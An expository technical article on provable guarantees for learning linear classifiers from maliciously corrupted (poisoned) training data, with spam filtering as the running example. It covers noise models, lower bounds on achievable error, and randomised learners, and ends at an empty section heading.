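# Learning linear classifiers from maliciously corrupted training data: provable guarantees and their limits

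## Linear classifiers and corrupted training data

A linear classifier sorts items into two classes by multiplying each measured feature of an item by a weight, adding the results and checking the sign of the total. A typical example is a spam filter, which turns each message into a list of numbers (how often certain words occur, how many links there are, how old the sender's domain is) and learns from past messages which weights separate spam from ordinary mail.

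The labels on those past messages often come from users. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, in *The War Against Spam*, say that Google's mail filtering relied heavily on people clicking "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Spammers can open accounts and click the same buttons. According to Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported masses of spam as legitimate mail to throw Gmail's filter off, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. That filter included a large linear classifier. One of the defences Bursztein recommends is capping the number of examples each user can contribute, which shrinks the spammers' share of the training data but will rarely bring it to zero.

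Suppose an adversary controls a fraction η of the training examples, called the noise rate, and nobody knows which ones. What can we still guarantee about the classifier's mistakes on legitimate mail? Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, likewise wants the classifier to do well on inputs from real users and ignores its performance on inputs from bots and spammers. Linear classifiers are simple enough to allow theorems about this, but for most of machine learning nobody can prove much. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes defences against attacks on learning systems as mostly empirical, adopted because they appear to work.

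Those theorems concern data poisoning, NIST's term for attacks in which the adversary inserts or modifies training samples. Their guarantees do not cover evasion, in which the adversary leaves the training data alone and alters the inputs to a finished classifier. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that when an email repeated the same multipart attachment, Gmail displayed only the last copy. The spammer then added an invisible first part full of reputable domain names.

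### The classifier and its error

Each message is a point x in d-dimensional space, where d is the number of features, and has a label y of +1 for spam or −1 for ordinary mail. A vector of weights w defines the classifier, which labels x with the sign of w·x. The points where w·x = 0 form a flat boundary, a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. All points on one side of it get the same label, which is why most papers call a linear classifier a halfspace.

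This boundary always passes through the origin. A boundary elsewhere needs an offset b, and the rule becomes the sign of w·x + b. Talwar and Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, both use the standard trick of removing the offset by appending a coordinate equal to 1 to every point and letting b be its weight. This adds one dimension but makes the proofs shorter.

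Honest examples come from a clean distribution D, a fixed but unknown source of pairs (x, y). In the basic setting some true classifier w* labels every clean example correctly. The error of a classifier w is the probability that it mislabels a fresh clean example:

err_D(w) = Pr[ y ≠ sign(w·x) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

An error of 0.02 means an average of two wrong answers per hundred honest messages. A filter with such a small error may still fail on the messages an attacker cares about. NIST lists targeted poisoning, which aims at a few chosen samples, as a separate type of attack.

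### Learning from clean examples

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, is the standard framework for proving that a classifier will be good. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) defines it as follows. The user picks a target error ε and a failure probability δ. The algorithm draws labelled examples at random and outputs a classifier that, with probability at least 1 − δ, has error at most ε. In the basic version, this must hold for every distribution D and every true classifier in the class. The definition must allow some error because a finite sample can miss rare kinds of message, and some chance of outright failure because the sample can be highly unrepresentative.

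How many examples does this take? Suppose for a moment that there are only N candidate classifiers. One whose error exceeds ε agrees with a random clean example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Adding this up over all the candidates, the chance that any bad one fits the whole sample is at most N·e^(−εm). That falls to δ once

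m ≥ (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)).

With a million candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, about 2,070 examples are enough to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits them all has error at most ε.

There are infinitely many linear classifiers, so ln N cannot be used directly. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces it. A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every possible labelling of those points, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. For example, straight lines in the plane can shatter three points at the corners of a triangle, since a line can cut off any subset of them. They cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line separates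 one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension is therefore three. For linear classifiers with an offset in d dimensions it is d + 1, and the number of clean examples required grows roughly like d/ε.

Learning a classifier requires an algorithm to find it as well as enough data. Learning theorists call an algorithm efficient when its running time is polynomial in quantities such as d and 1/ε, so that doubling the number of features multiplies the time by some fixed factor instead of squaring it. Finding a classifier efficiently is easy on clean data. As Servedio explains, each labelled example gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities in polynomial time.

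The counting argument relied on random honest examples to expose bad classifiers and on the true classifier to fit every example. Corruption undermines both assumptions, and a single false report can leave the linear program with no solution. Empirical risk minimisation drops the requirement of a perfect fit and chooses the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training set, but this is computationally hard in general for linear classifiers.

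### The hinge loss

The trouble with counting mistakes is that the count gives no direction. Nudge the weights a little and usually nothing changes; nudge them a bit further and the count jumps. Practitioners therefore minimise a smoother stand-in. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, charges each example

max(0, 1 − y w·x).

The score y w·x is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The hinge loss falls with slope −1 until the score reaches 1, then stays at zero. Every mistake has a loss of at least 1, so the total hinge loss is at least the number of mistakes. The hinge loss is also convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and standard methods can minimise it efficiently.

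Take the weights w = (4, 3), a vector of length 5, and three points:

| Point x | Label y | Score y w·x | Hinge loss | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2) | +1 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0) | +1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | −1 | −2.0 | 3.0 | 1 |

The first point is on the correct side of the boundary and far enough from it that its loss is zero. The second is also on the correct side, but its loss is positive because it is only 0.4/5 = 0.08 from the boundary, and the loss reaches zero only at a distance of 1/5 = 0.2. The third is on the wrong side, and its loss is three times what it would add to a plain count of mistakes.

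A point with a score below 1 pulls the weights w in the direction y x, with a strength equal to the length of x, however wrong the classifier is. A point with a score above 1 does not pull. Here the second point pulls by (0.1, 0) and the third by (−0.2, −0.4). If the third label is a spammer's lie, it adds a lot to the loss, but its pull is limited, so the adversary needs many points pulling the same way to do serious damage. Talwar's analysis uses this limit by working with the balance of pulls at the minimum, and it never requires the loss itself to be small.

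### Margin, shape and the scale 1/√d

Theorems about corrupted data nearly always assume something about the clean points, commonly a margin. If the points are scaled so that none is longer than 1, and w* is scaled to length exactly 1, the margin γ is the smallest value of y w*·x over the clean points, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest of them. Only clean points have to be at least γ from the boundary; the adversary may put points wherever the rules of the attack allow. Talwar states the same condition by giving w* length 1/γ and requiring y w*·x to be at least 1 on the clean points, so that the true classifier has zero hinge loss on all of them. The weights in the table, with length 5, correspond to a margin of 0.2.

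A margin of 0.2 is modest in two dimensions but very large in ten thousand. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so their average is 1/d and a typical coordinate has size about 1/√d. Since any fixed direction can serve as a coordinate axis, a typical unit vector extends only about 1/√d along it. With d = 10,000 that is 0.01, and if the points are spread evenly over the sphere, fewer than one in 100,000 extends as far as 0.05 in a given direction. Requiring even a small margin can therefore be a strong assumption. Shen also notes that a margin must be at least of order 1/√d to reduce the number of examples below what the VC dimension already gives.

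The other common assumption is that the data distribution is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is a concave function. A straight line between two points on the graph of the logarithm therefore never rises above the graph. For a Gaussian, this graph is a downward parabola. Exponential and logistic distributions are also log-concave, as is a uniform distribution over a convex body. A log-concave density has a single peak or plateau, and its tails decay at least exponentially fast. A density with two separate peaks is not log-concave, so data with several distinct clusters has to be modeled as a mixture of log-concave distributions, one for each cluster.

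A distribution is isotropic if its mean is zero and its variance is 1 in every direction, which makes it a round cloud centred at the origin. In d dimensions the points of such a cloud have length about √d. Shrink them to length about 1 and the variance in each direction becomes 1/d, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, the same scale again. (For mixtures, authors often apply "isotropic" to the spread of each cluster and let the centres sit elsewhere.)

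Assumptions about margin and shape are hard to satisfy together. If a round cloud of data is centred on the boundary, the boundary runs through its densest part, leaving no empty strip to serve as a margin. Talwar raises this objection to earlier work on isotropic data. Shen points out that the two assumptions are compatible when the clusters are concentrated enough and their centres are far enough from the boundary. For a long time researchers studied the assumptions separately, and a theorem that relies on one gives no guarantee for data that satisfies only the other.

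The data determine the dimension and the margin, the attack determines the noise rate, and the user chooses ε and δ. For this reason, Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, objects to theorems whose required margin grows as ε shrinks. Under such theorems, a user who wants more accuracy needs better-separated data, but the user cannot change the margin.

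### Error on which data?

In this literature, "error" can mean error on the whole corrupted sample or error on the honest data alone, and confusing the two makes some guarantees look much better than they are. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 user reports, 900 honest and 100 from spammers. Classifier A agrees with every honest report and none of the spammers' reports. Classifier B agrees with all the spammers' reports but gets 100 of the honest ones wrong. Both have an error of 10% on the whole sample, but on the honest reports A's error is zero and B's is 100/900, or about 11%. Testing on held-out reports does not help, because they contain the same proportion of dishonest reports.

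Talwar notes that earlier algorithms for this kind of corruption were designed to achieve a total error close to η over honest and corrupted examples combined. If all the mistakes fall on honest examples, the error on clean data is close to η/(1 − η), and no learner can do better without further assumptions.

Agnostic learning, which Servedio's survey also covers, measures error on the data as given, counting odd labels like any others. The learner assumes nothing about where the labels come from and tries to make nearly as few mistakes as the best classifier in the class. This suits problems where the labels are genuine but don't follow a linear boundary. When labels have been maliciously corrupted, a low error on them is worth little, so error should be measured on the clean distribution.

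Anyone who needs to obtain or judge such a guarantee should first establish what the adversary can do, because a theorem about flipped labels does not cover invented messages. The next step is to find the lowest error that any learner could achieve under that attack, since trying to go below it is wasted effort. The choice of algorithm then depends largely on whether the clean data has a margin, a known shape, both or neither. The last step is to check that the actual data meets the theorem's conditions.

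## Stating what the adversary may do

Researchers have defined several kinds of adversary, which differ in who picks the examples to corrupt, whether the adversary can change the points or only the labels, and how much of the sample it sees before acting. Noise rates for different adversaries are not directly comparable, since a tolerance of 10% against one may amount to less than 5% against another.

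| Model | Who picks the examples | What may change | What the adversary sees first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | Chance | Labels, which always flip | There is no adversary |
| Adversarial label noise | The adversary | Labels only | The whole clean sample |
| Malicious noise | Chance | Points and labels | Earlier examples, not later ones |
| Nasty noise | The adversary | Points and labels | The whole clean sample |
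| Heavy contamination | Nobody: the adversary only adds | Clean examples stay as they are | The whole clean sample |

Every adversary here also knows the true classifier, the clean distribution and the learning algorithm. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, so that the guarantee doesn't depend on keeping anything secret.

Papers use different names for nasty noise. Statisticians call it "strong contamination", and Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, call it "bounded contamination". Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, classifies it as a poisoning attack and reserves "noise" for models in which the examples open to tampering are chosen at random.

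### One sample under five models

In a hypothetical clean sample of 1,000 emails, 150 are invoices, all correctly labelled as ordinary mail. A rival classifier labels invoices as spam but otherwise agrees with the true classifier, so its error on clean mail is about 15%. Can corruption at η = 0.1 make the rival err less often than the true classifier on the training set?

Random label flips are very unlikely to make the rival classifier fit the data as well as the true one. In this model, which Angluin and Laird (1988) analysed in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, each label flips independently with probability η. With η = 0.1, about 100 labels in the example flip, some 15 of them on invoices. The true classifier then makes about 100 mistakes, while the rival makes about 220, with 135 on invoices whose labels did not flip and 85 on flipped labels elsewhere. In general, a classifier with clean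 error e disagrees with a fraction η + (1 − 2η)e of the noisy labels, which rises with e as long as η is below 1/2. The noise therefore preserves the ranking of classifiers on average, and as Diochnos explains, empirical risk minimisation still works if the sample is large enough. It also works for any η below 1/2 when examples are selected at random with probability η and an adversary decides whether to flip each selected label, because every label the adversary leaves alone agrees with the true classifier.

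Under adversarial label noise, the adversary chooses which labels to flip. If it flips 100 of the 150 invoice labels, the true classifier makes 100 mistakes and the rival makes 50. A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of flips grows with it.

Malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985, lets the adversary change the points as well as the labels, but chance determines which examples it can corrupt. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, describe a source that returns a clean example with probability 1 − η and otherwise returns any example the adversary chooses. They had in mind an occasionally faulty teacher or unreliable communication equipment, where errors may be rare but can take any form. With η = 0.1, the adversary controls about 100 examples in a sample of 1,000, and usually between 80 and 120. If it replaces 100 examples with fake invoices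 labelled spam, about 135 honest invoices remain, so the true classifier makes 100 mistakes on the sample, while one that marks every invoice as spam makes about 135. The 900 or so clean examples are still a random sample of honest mail.

Kearns and Li mention a stronger model, in which the adversary may alter a fixed fraction of the sample in any way, to describe error bursts from failing equipment. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz studied a model of this kind in *PAC learning with nasty noise* (2002). Their adversary reads all 1,000 examples, then replaces about 100 of its choice with its own. The exact number is random, as under malicious noise; Klivans and colleagues cap it at ηn instead. Replacing 100 honest invoices with fakes leaves only 50 honest ones, so the rival wins with 50 mistakes to 100. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) points out that nasty noise generalises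 both malicious noise and adversarial label noise, so a guarantee against it covers both at the same noise rate.

Nasty noise is stronger than malicious noise mainly because it allows deletion. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the nasty adversary as removing ηn examples and then adding ηn, while the malicious adversary adds ηn examples to (1 − η)n honest ones that it cannot change. If the sample had contained 90 invoices instead of 150, a nasty adversary could have removed them all. Under malicious noise about 81 would survive, and even if fakes outnumbered them, the conflicting labels would show that someone had tampered with invoices.

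The heavy contamination model covers data in which honest examples may be a minority. In the definition by Klivans and colleagues, the adversary sees m clean examples and adds arbitrary ones until the total is at most Q·m. It cannot delete clean examples, because removing an arbitrary share of them would turn the task into a separate problem, learning from truncated data. At η = 0.1, there are 900 honest examples and 100 added ones, Q is about 1.11, and the effect on the invoices is the same as under malicious noise. The model is more interesting at Q = 10, with 100 honest examples and 900 added ones. The error bound is Q times the lowest fraction of mistakes that any classifier in the class makes on the whole data set, plus ε. If the best classifier gets 20 of the 1,000 examples wrong, the bound is 10 × 0.02, or 20%, plus ε. The learner cannot tell which examples are honest, so the bound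 has to cover the case where all 20 mistakes fall on the 100 honest ones. If the added labels are coin flips, even the best classifier gets hundreds of examples wrong, and the bound exceeds 100%.

### From counts to rates

Theorems are about rates, but an investigation usually turns up a count. If an attacker inserts k examples among n clean ones, then

η = k/(n + k).

Adding 100 fake reports to 1,000 honest ones gives a corruption rate η of 9.1%. Reaching 10% takes about 111 fake reports, 50% takes 1,000, and 90% takes 9,000. The ratio Q in heavy contamination is 1/(1 − η). Relabeling or replacing reports leaves the total unchanged, so altering 100 out of 1,000 gives exactly 10%.

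Counting only false records understates the corruption when an adversary deletes data. If an insider removes 80 of 1,000 records and adds nothing, this count gives a rate of zero. The learner should instead pad the data with 80 arbitrary examples and apply a nasty-noise theorem at a rate of 8%, since the insider could have replaced the deleted records with those same examples. If the insider deletes r of n records and inserts k, with k at least r, the rate is k/(n − r + k). For example, deleting 80 of 1,000 records and inserting 100 gives 100/1,020, or 9.8%.

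Malicious-noise theorems assume that the number of corrupted examples is random, so applying one to a known count requires a noise rate somewhat above the known fraction. Someone who knows that 100 of 1,000 examples are insertions might use the guarantee at η = 0.12. At that rate, the adversary controls at least 100 examples with probability about 98%, and it can always supply honest examples for any beyond the 100.

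### Does it help to hide the data?

Seeing the sample before corrupting it helps an adversary less than one might expect. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) compare an adaptive adversary, which sees the sample first, with an oblivious one, which must commit to a corrupted distribution before the sample is drawn. They prove that any algorithm that withstands the oblivious adversary can be made to withstand the adaptive one by collecting a much larger sample and running the algorithm on a random part of it. The adaptive adversary can tailor its changes to the full sample, but it doesn't know which examples the algorithm will use.

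Blanc and Valiant suggest that practitioners who are unsure which model applies should try subsampling. Following the theorem literally would take too many examples. Its sample size grows as n⁴, so an algorithm that needs 1,000 examples would need roughly a trillion, before counting the other factors. Some increase is unavoidable, since for some statistical tasks the sighted adversary provably forces a polynomially larger sample. Still, the result means that the adversary's knowledge of the sample rarely makes a problem intractable, although its power to delete examples can.

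### From malicious noise to nasty noise

Many guarantees cover only malicious noise. Blanc and colleagues found that, for efficient algorithms, what such a guarantee implies about nasty noise depends on what the algorithm assumes about the clean distribution. With unlimited computing time, empirical risk minimisation achieves an error proportional to η under both kinds of noise.

Suppose first that an efficient algorithm reaches error ε under malicious noise at rate η, whatever the clean distribution. A modified version then reaches an error of about

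ε(1 − η) + η

under nasty noise at the same rate. (The theorem includes a factor of 1.01, which can be brought as close to 1 as desired.)

The proof treats deletion as a change of distribution. The first step assumes an adversary that corrupts the clean distribution D itself, removing a fraction η of its probability and putting false examples in its place. Rescaling what remains of D gives a distribution D′ of correctly labelled mail, perhaps with hardly any invoices. The learner's data then come from D′ with a fraction η of insertions, which the malicious-noise guarantee covers. Since the algorithm works on every distribution, its classifier has error at most ε on D′. The distribution D′ makes up a fraction 1 − η of D, so even if the classifier gets everything in the removed part wrong, its error on D is at most (1 − η)ε + η. Subsampling then extends the result to an adversary that sees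 the sample.

Subsampling makes it hard to achieve a very small failure probability δ. On clean data, the usual remedy is to train on several batches and keep the classifier that does best on held-out examples. A nasty adversary can defeat this by coordinating its changes across the batches and the held-out set. Blanc and colleagues instead split the data at random, train one classifier on each part, and label each new point with one of these classifiers, picked at random.

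With η = 0.1, an error of 12% under malicious noise becomes 20.8% under nasty noise. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that no general conversion can do better.

The argument works as long as D′ still meets the algorithm's assumptions. Deleting examples cannot shrink a margin, so the conversion also works for an algorithm that assumes only that D has a margin. It fails for an algorithm that assumes log-concave data, because a Gaussian with a piece cut out of the middle is no longer log-concave.

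If one-way functions exist, there is no general conversion for algorithms that rely on one fixed distribution. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and their existence is one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography. Under this assumption, Blanc and colleagues show that for any factor r, there is a class of classifiers on uniformly distributed data that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

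On one part of the domain, the "key side", the labels of each classifier in the construction encode a codeword, with each bit repeated over a whole block of points. On the "value side", the labels come from a pseudorandom function whose key depends on the codeword, and they look random to anyone without the key. A malicious adversary cannot remove the honest examples in a block. It can at most add enough examples with the opposite label to make the bit unreadable, and the learner can detect that the bit is missing. The code can recover from many missing bits, which leaves a short list of candidates to test against the data. A nasty adversary can change a bit without being detected. Since the codewords contain very few 1s, it needs only a small budget to turn them all into 0s. Every codeword then looks the same, and the learner has no information about the key.

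This class is artificial, and the noise rates are tiny. For r = 2, the proof uses a nasty noise rate of 2⁻¹⁶, or about 0.0015%. The result does not show that linear classifiers behave this way, but it does mean that an algorithm relying on the shape of the data needs its own proof for nasty noise. Such proofs exist for linear classifiers. For example, *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) uses a new analysis to show that an existing algorithm withstands nasty noise.

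The loss is much smaller for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, discarding any pair that has the same point with opposite labels. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η on a fixed distribution, then an efficient algorithm tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2 on that distribution, with almost the same error. A malicious adversary can in effect delete an honest example by inserting a copy with the opposite label, because the algorithm then discards both. Adding the false example takes a second insertion, so imitating one nasty replacement takes two malicious insertions. A tolerance of 100 malicious examples in 1,000 thus becomes a tolerance of just under 50 nasty ones. Blanc and colleagues also prove, again assuming one-way functions exist, that the factor of two is unavoidable.

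A contradictory pair, the same point x with both labels, doesn't affect which classifier empirical risk minimisation chooses, because it adds exactly one mistake to every classifier's count. It can still affect the weights chosen by minimising hinge loss, because its total loss is 2 when w·x lies between −1 and 1, but 1 + |w·x| outside that range. Discarding such pairs before training would fix this, but the original malicious-noise guarantee would then need a new proof, because the adversary could use the discarding step to delete honest data.

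### Which model fits which data

Malicious noise is usually the right model for user reports, because spammers can file as many reports as they like but cannot change or remove anyone else's. If their reports might outnumber the honest ones, heavy contamination is the right model. If a mail provider drops every message with conflicting reports, spammers can delete honest examples by contradicting them, so the provider should assume nasty noise.

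Hired labellers, such as those on Amazon Mechanical Turk, usually control labels but not points. If they choose what to label, dishonest ones can concentrate their false labels on invoices, and the model is adversarial label noise. If the operator takes the easy precaution of assigning items at random, chance determines which items dishonest labellers can mislabel. This is the far milder case, in which empirical risk minimisation works at any noise rate below 1/2.

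For scraped data, the right noise model depends on what the attacker can do to the source. An attacker who can only publish new pages is inserting examples, so malicious noise or heavy contamination fits. Nasty noise fits an attacker who can edit or take down existing pages before the crawl, or an insider with write access to the training database. When the attacker's abilities are unclear but most of the data is surely honest, nasty noise is the safe assumption, though it brings a higher error bound and a narrower choice of algorithms.

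A guarantee that assumes too weak an adversary can fail completely. Klivans and colleagues give the example of a standard method for adversarial label noise, which fits a polynomial to the labels. If the adversary can also move points, a single example far enough from the origin can make the right polynomial fit the data arbitrarily badly. The hinge loss has the same weakness if the points can be any length, since an example 1,000 times as long as the others can affect the weights as much as 1,000 of them together.

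Deletion is harder to catch because the remaining data can look consistent. If an insider removes all the honest invoices before anyone splits the data into training and test sets, neither set will contain any, and a filter that blocks every invoice will pass the test.

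## Finding the lowest error any learner can reach

Under malicious noise at rate η, no learner that gives fixed answers can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η) on arbitrary clean data. Kearns and Li proved this by constructing two situations that produce the same training data but have different correct answers. An assumption about the clean data can lower the bound only by ruling out such pairs.

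### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose all mail consists of copies of two messages, u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). v is obvious spam, while u is an invoice template that may or may not be fraudulent. Two linear classifiers are plausible. One has weights (1, 1) and labels both messages spam (+1). The other has weights (−1, 1) and labels v spam but u ordinary mail (−1). Their labels differ only on u, which makes up a share β of uncorrupted mail.

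In world A the invoice is fraudulent, and whenever chance hands the adversary an example, it submits u with the label "ordinary". In world B the invoice is genuine, and the adversary submits u with the label "spam". Training examples then arrive with these probabilities:

| Example | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| u, spam | (1 − η)β | η |
| u, ordinary | η | (1 − η)β |
| v, spam | (1 − η)(1 − β) | (1 − η)(1 − β) |

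The two columns are identical when (1 − η)β = η, or β = η/(1 − η). The data then contain no information about which world produced them, however many examples the learner collects. A deterministic classifier must give u one label, which is wrong in one of the two worlds. Its error in that world is β = η/(1 − η).

A learner that chooses between the two classifiers at random during training still can't meet the PAC guarantee. In at least one of the worlds, it picks the wrong classifier with probability 1/2 or more, and the guarantee allows only a small failure probability δ.

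Kearns and Li state the result as a limit on the noise rate. Setting ε = η/(1 − η) and solving for η gives

η = ε/(1 + ε),

so a learner that must guarantee error ε needs a noise rate below ε/(1 + ε). (An adversary with a higher rate than the construction requires can simply submit honest examples part of the time.) Their version uses four points instead of two, because their learner requests positive and negative examples from separate sources.

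At η = 0.1 the floor is 0.1/0.9, or 11.1%. A user who wants an error of 10% needs a noise rate below 9.1%.

If an adversary inserts k examples among n clean ones, η is k/(n + k) and the floor η/(1 − η) is k/n. With 900 honest reports and 100 fake ones, the floor is 1/9. The training set might hold 200 reports on the invoice template, 100 for each label, and 800 reports on other spam. The 100 template reports with one of the labels are fake, but nothing in the training set shows which label that is. Once k reaches n, the adversary can contradict every honest report, and a fixed classifier may be wrong on all mail.

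### Empirical risk minimisation reaches the floor

A learner with unlimited computing time can match this bound by empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The true classifier fits all n honest examples, so it makes at most k mistakes on the training set, and the classifier that ERM selects also makes at most k. It therefore gets at most k of the n honest examples wrong. Under malicious noise the honest examples are still a random sample of clean mail, so with enough of them the error on fresh mail is at most k/n plus a small sampling error.

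Kearns and Li's own guarantee was looser. It requires η below ε/4, so at η = 0.1 it bounds the error only at about 40%, and their proof covers finite classes. But the guarantee applies to any classifier that disagrees with at most a fraction ε/2 of the sample, so the learner doesn't have to minimize disagreements exactly.

Getting close to the lowest achievable error takes a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* measures this closeness by Δ = ε/(1 + ε) − η, where η is the actual noise rate and ε/(1 + ε) is the highest rate at which error ε is possible. For a class of VC dimension V, learners that output deterministic classifiers need on the order of ε/Δ² + V/Δ examples. When Δ is small compared with ε, ERM needs at least about Vε/Δ² examples on the worst distributions.

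With 10,000 features (V = 10,001), η = 0.1 and a target error of 12%, Δ is 1/140. The general lower bound is then about 1.4 million examples, and ERM needs about 23.5 million. Relaxing the target to 20% cuts the general bound to about 150,000. These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, so only their ratios mean much, but the ratios are a good reason not to set a target just above the floor.

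### Nasty noise doubles the error

A nasty adversary can push the error of a deterministic classifier up to 2η. Bshouty and colleagues proved this using a similar pair of worlds, and Blanc recounts the proof. Suppose the invoice template makes up a share 2η of clean mail. At η = 0.1, a clean sample of 1,000 contains about 200 copies, all correctly labeled. The adversary changes the label on 100 of them. The learner then sees 100 copies with each label whether the invoice is genuine or fraudulent, so any fixed label for the invoice is wrong on 20% of mail in one of the two cases.

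The power to delete accounts for the difference: 100 malicious insertions neutralise only 100 honest examples, while 100 nasty replacements neutralise 200.

ERM again matches the bound. Its classifier makes at most ηm mistakes on a corrupted sample of size m, since the true classifier makes no more than that. Because the corrupted sample differs from the clean one in ηm places, ERM's classifier is wrong on at most 2ηm of the clean examples.

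The adversary in this construction changed only labels, so the 2η floor also holds for adversarial label noise. In the agnostic-learning literature, the error of about η often reported for ERM in this setting is measured on the corrupted labels.

### What a coin flip buys

All these proofs use the fact that a deterministic classifier must commit to one answer on the invoice template. A randomised hypothesis doesn't have to. If it flips a fair coin each time the template arrives, it is wrong half the time in both worlds, so under malicious noise its error is

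½ · η/(1 − η),

or 5.6% at η = 0.1 instead of 11.1%. No other bias does better in both worlds. A classifier that answers "spam" with probability q has error β(1 − q) in world A and βq in world B, and the larger of the two is at least β/2.

The coin improves only the worst case. If the two worlds were equally likely, a fixed guess would also be wrong on β/2 of mail on average, because it would be wrong on none of the mail in one world and on β of it in the other. Whether randomizing is worthwhile depends on the application. A provider that blocks a random half of a company's genuine invoices still causes a serious problem, though a smaller one than if it blocked them all.

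In the example it is obvious where to flip the coin. In general, an unlimited number of candidate classifiers disagree in overlapping regions, and the learner must choose the coin's bias at every point. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues proved in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999) that half the deterministic floor is the limit for randomised hypotheses, and they found two strategies that partly achieve it. One reaches the limit but needs a sample larger than the set of possible points, so that the learner can memorise the labels. The other needs a sample only roughly proportional to the VC dimension, but its error is 6/7 of the deterministic floor, or 9.5% at η = 0.1. It also requires a combinatorial search for which no efficient method is known, even if the learner can already solve ERM problems.

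Randomisation also reduces the number of examples needed near the deterministic limit. According to *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, a randomised learner can reach error ε with on the order of V/ε examples at noise rates slightly above ε/(1 + ε). For the 12% target above, that is about 83,000 examples, compared with 1.4 million for a learner restricted to fixed answers.

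Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues asked whether a learner could reach the full factor of 1/2 with a sample of reasonable size. The question stayed open until April 2026, when Blanc answered yes.

### How Blanc's learner works

Blanc's hypothesis assigns each point x a number h(x) between −1 and 1 and answers +1 with probability (1 + h(x))/2. It answers +1 or −1 with equal probability when h(x) is 0, always answers +1 when h(x) is 1, and always answers −1 when h(x) is −1.

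The learner looks for an h such that, for every classifier c in the class, the expected number of mistakes h makes on the examples c gets right is at most half the number of examples c gets wrong. The true classifier is in the class and gets all n honest examples right and at most k examples wrong. So h makes at most k/2 expected mistakes on the honest examples, an error of at most k/(2n). The learner doesn't need to know k or which classifier is the true one.

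In the sample with 100 invoice reports for each label, both plausible classifiers get 100 examples wrong. For each classifier, labeling by a fair coin flip gives an expected 50 mistakes on the 100 invoice reports that classifier gets right, so the coin flip meets the condition exactly.

Blanc writes this condition as a loss, the average over the sample of

c(x)y · (2 − h(x)y) − h(x)y,

which must be at most zero for every c. Where c is right, this expression equals 2 − 2h(x)y, which is four times the probability that h is wrong. Where c is wrong, it equals −2 whatever h does. For a fixed c the loss is linear in h, and that makes the next step possible.

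To determine whether an h that satisfies all these conditions at once always exists, Blanc uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a result about two-player games. Here the learner chooses h, and an opponent chooses c to make the loss large. The theorem lets Blanc ask an easier question, which is whether the learner has a good reply to every random mixture of classifiers when it knows the mixture. If it does, the theorem guarantees a single randomised reply that works against every individual classifier.

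Replying to a known mixture is easy. Let t be the average label that its classifiers give to x, and let the reply at that point be h(x) = g(t). The average loss there is 2ty − g(t)(t + y), which is at most zero for both possible labels if

2t/(1 + t) ≤ g(t) ≤ 2t/(1 − t).

If 60% of the mixture votes +1, then t = 0.2 and g(t) must lie between 0.33 and 0.5. The reply should therefore be +1 with a probability between 67% and 75%, which is higher than the 60% vote share.

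When the mixture's vote is nearly tied, the probability of answering +1 must differ from 50% by exactly twice as much as the vote does. If 60% of the mixture votes +1, a single classifier drawn at random answers +1 with probability 60%, which is too low. A majority vote of seven randomly drawn classifiers slightly overshoots the target near a tie. Blanc therefore uses a majority of seven with probability 16/19 and a single classifier otherwise, which turns a 60% vote into a 69% probability of answering +1. Seven is the smallest number of classifiers that works, because a majority of five multiplies the difference from 50% by only 1.875 near a tie.

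Taking a majority vote of only a few classifiers keeps the sample size down. Majority votes of seven classifiers have a VC dimension of the same order as V, so about V/ε² examples are enough for an error of ½·η/(1 − η) + ε. For a slightly larger error of (½ + α)·η/(1 − η) + ε, with α > 0 fixed, the number of examples needed grows only like V/ε, apart from logarithmic factors.

To find h, the algorithm keeps a weighted list of classifiers. In each round it computes the reply to that list, finds the classifier that violates the condition most, and adds it to the list. This search is an ERM problem in which each example has weight 2 − h(x)y, so an example that the current h is certain to get wrong weighs three times as much as one it is certain to get right. About 1/ε rounds are enough. The ERM step limits the speed of each round, and it is computationally hard in general for linear classifiers.

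### Why the votes are necessary

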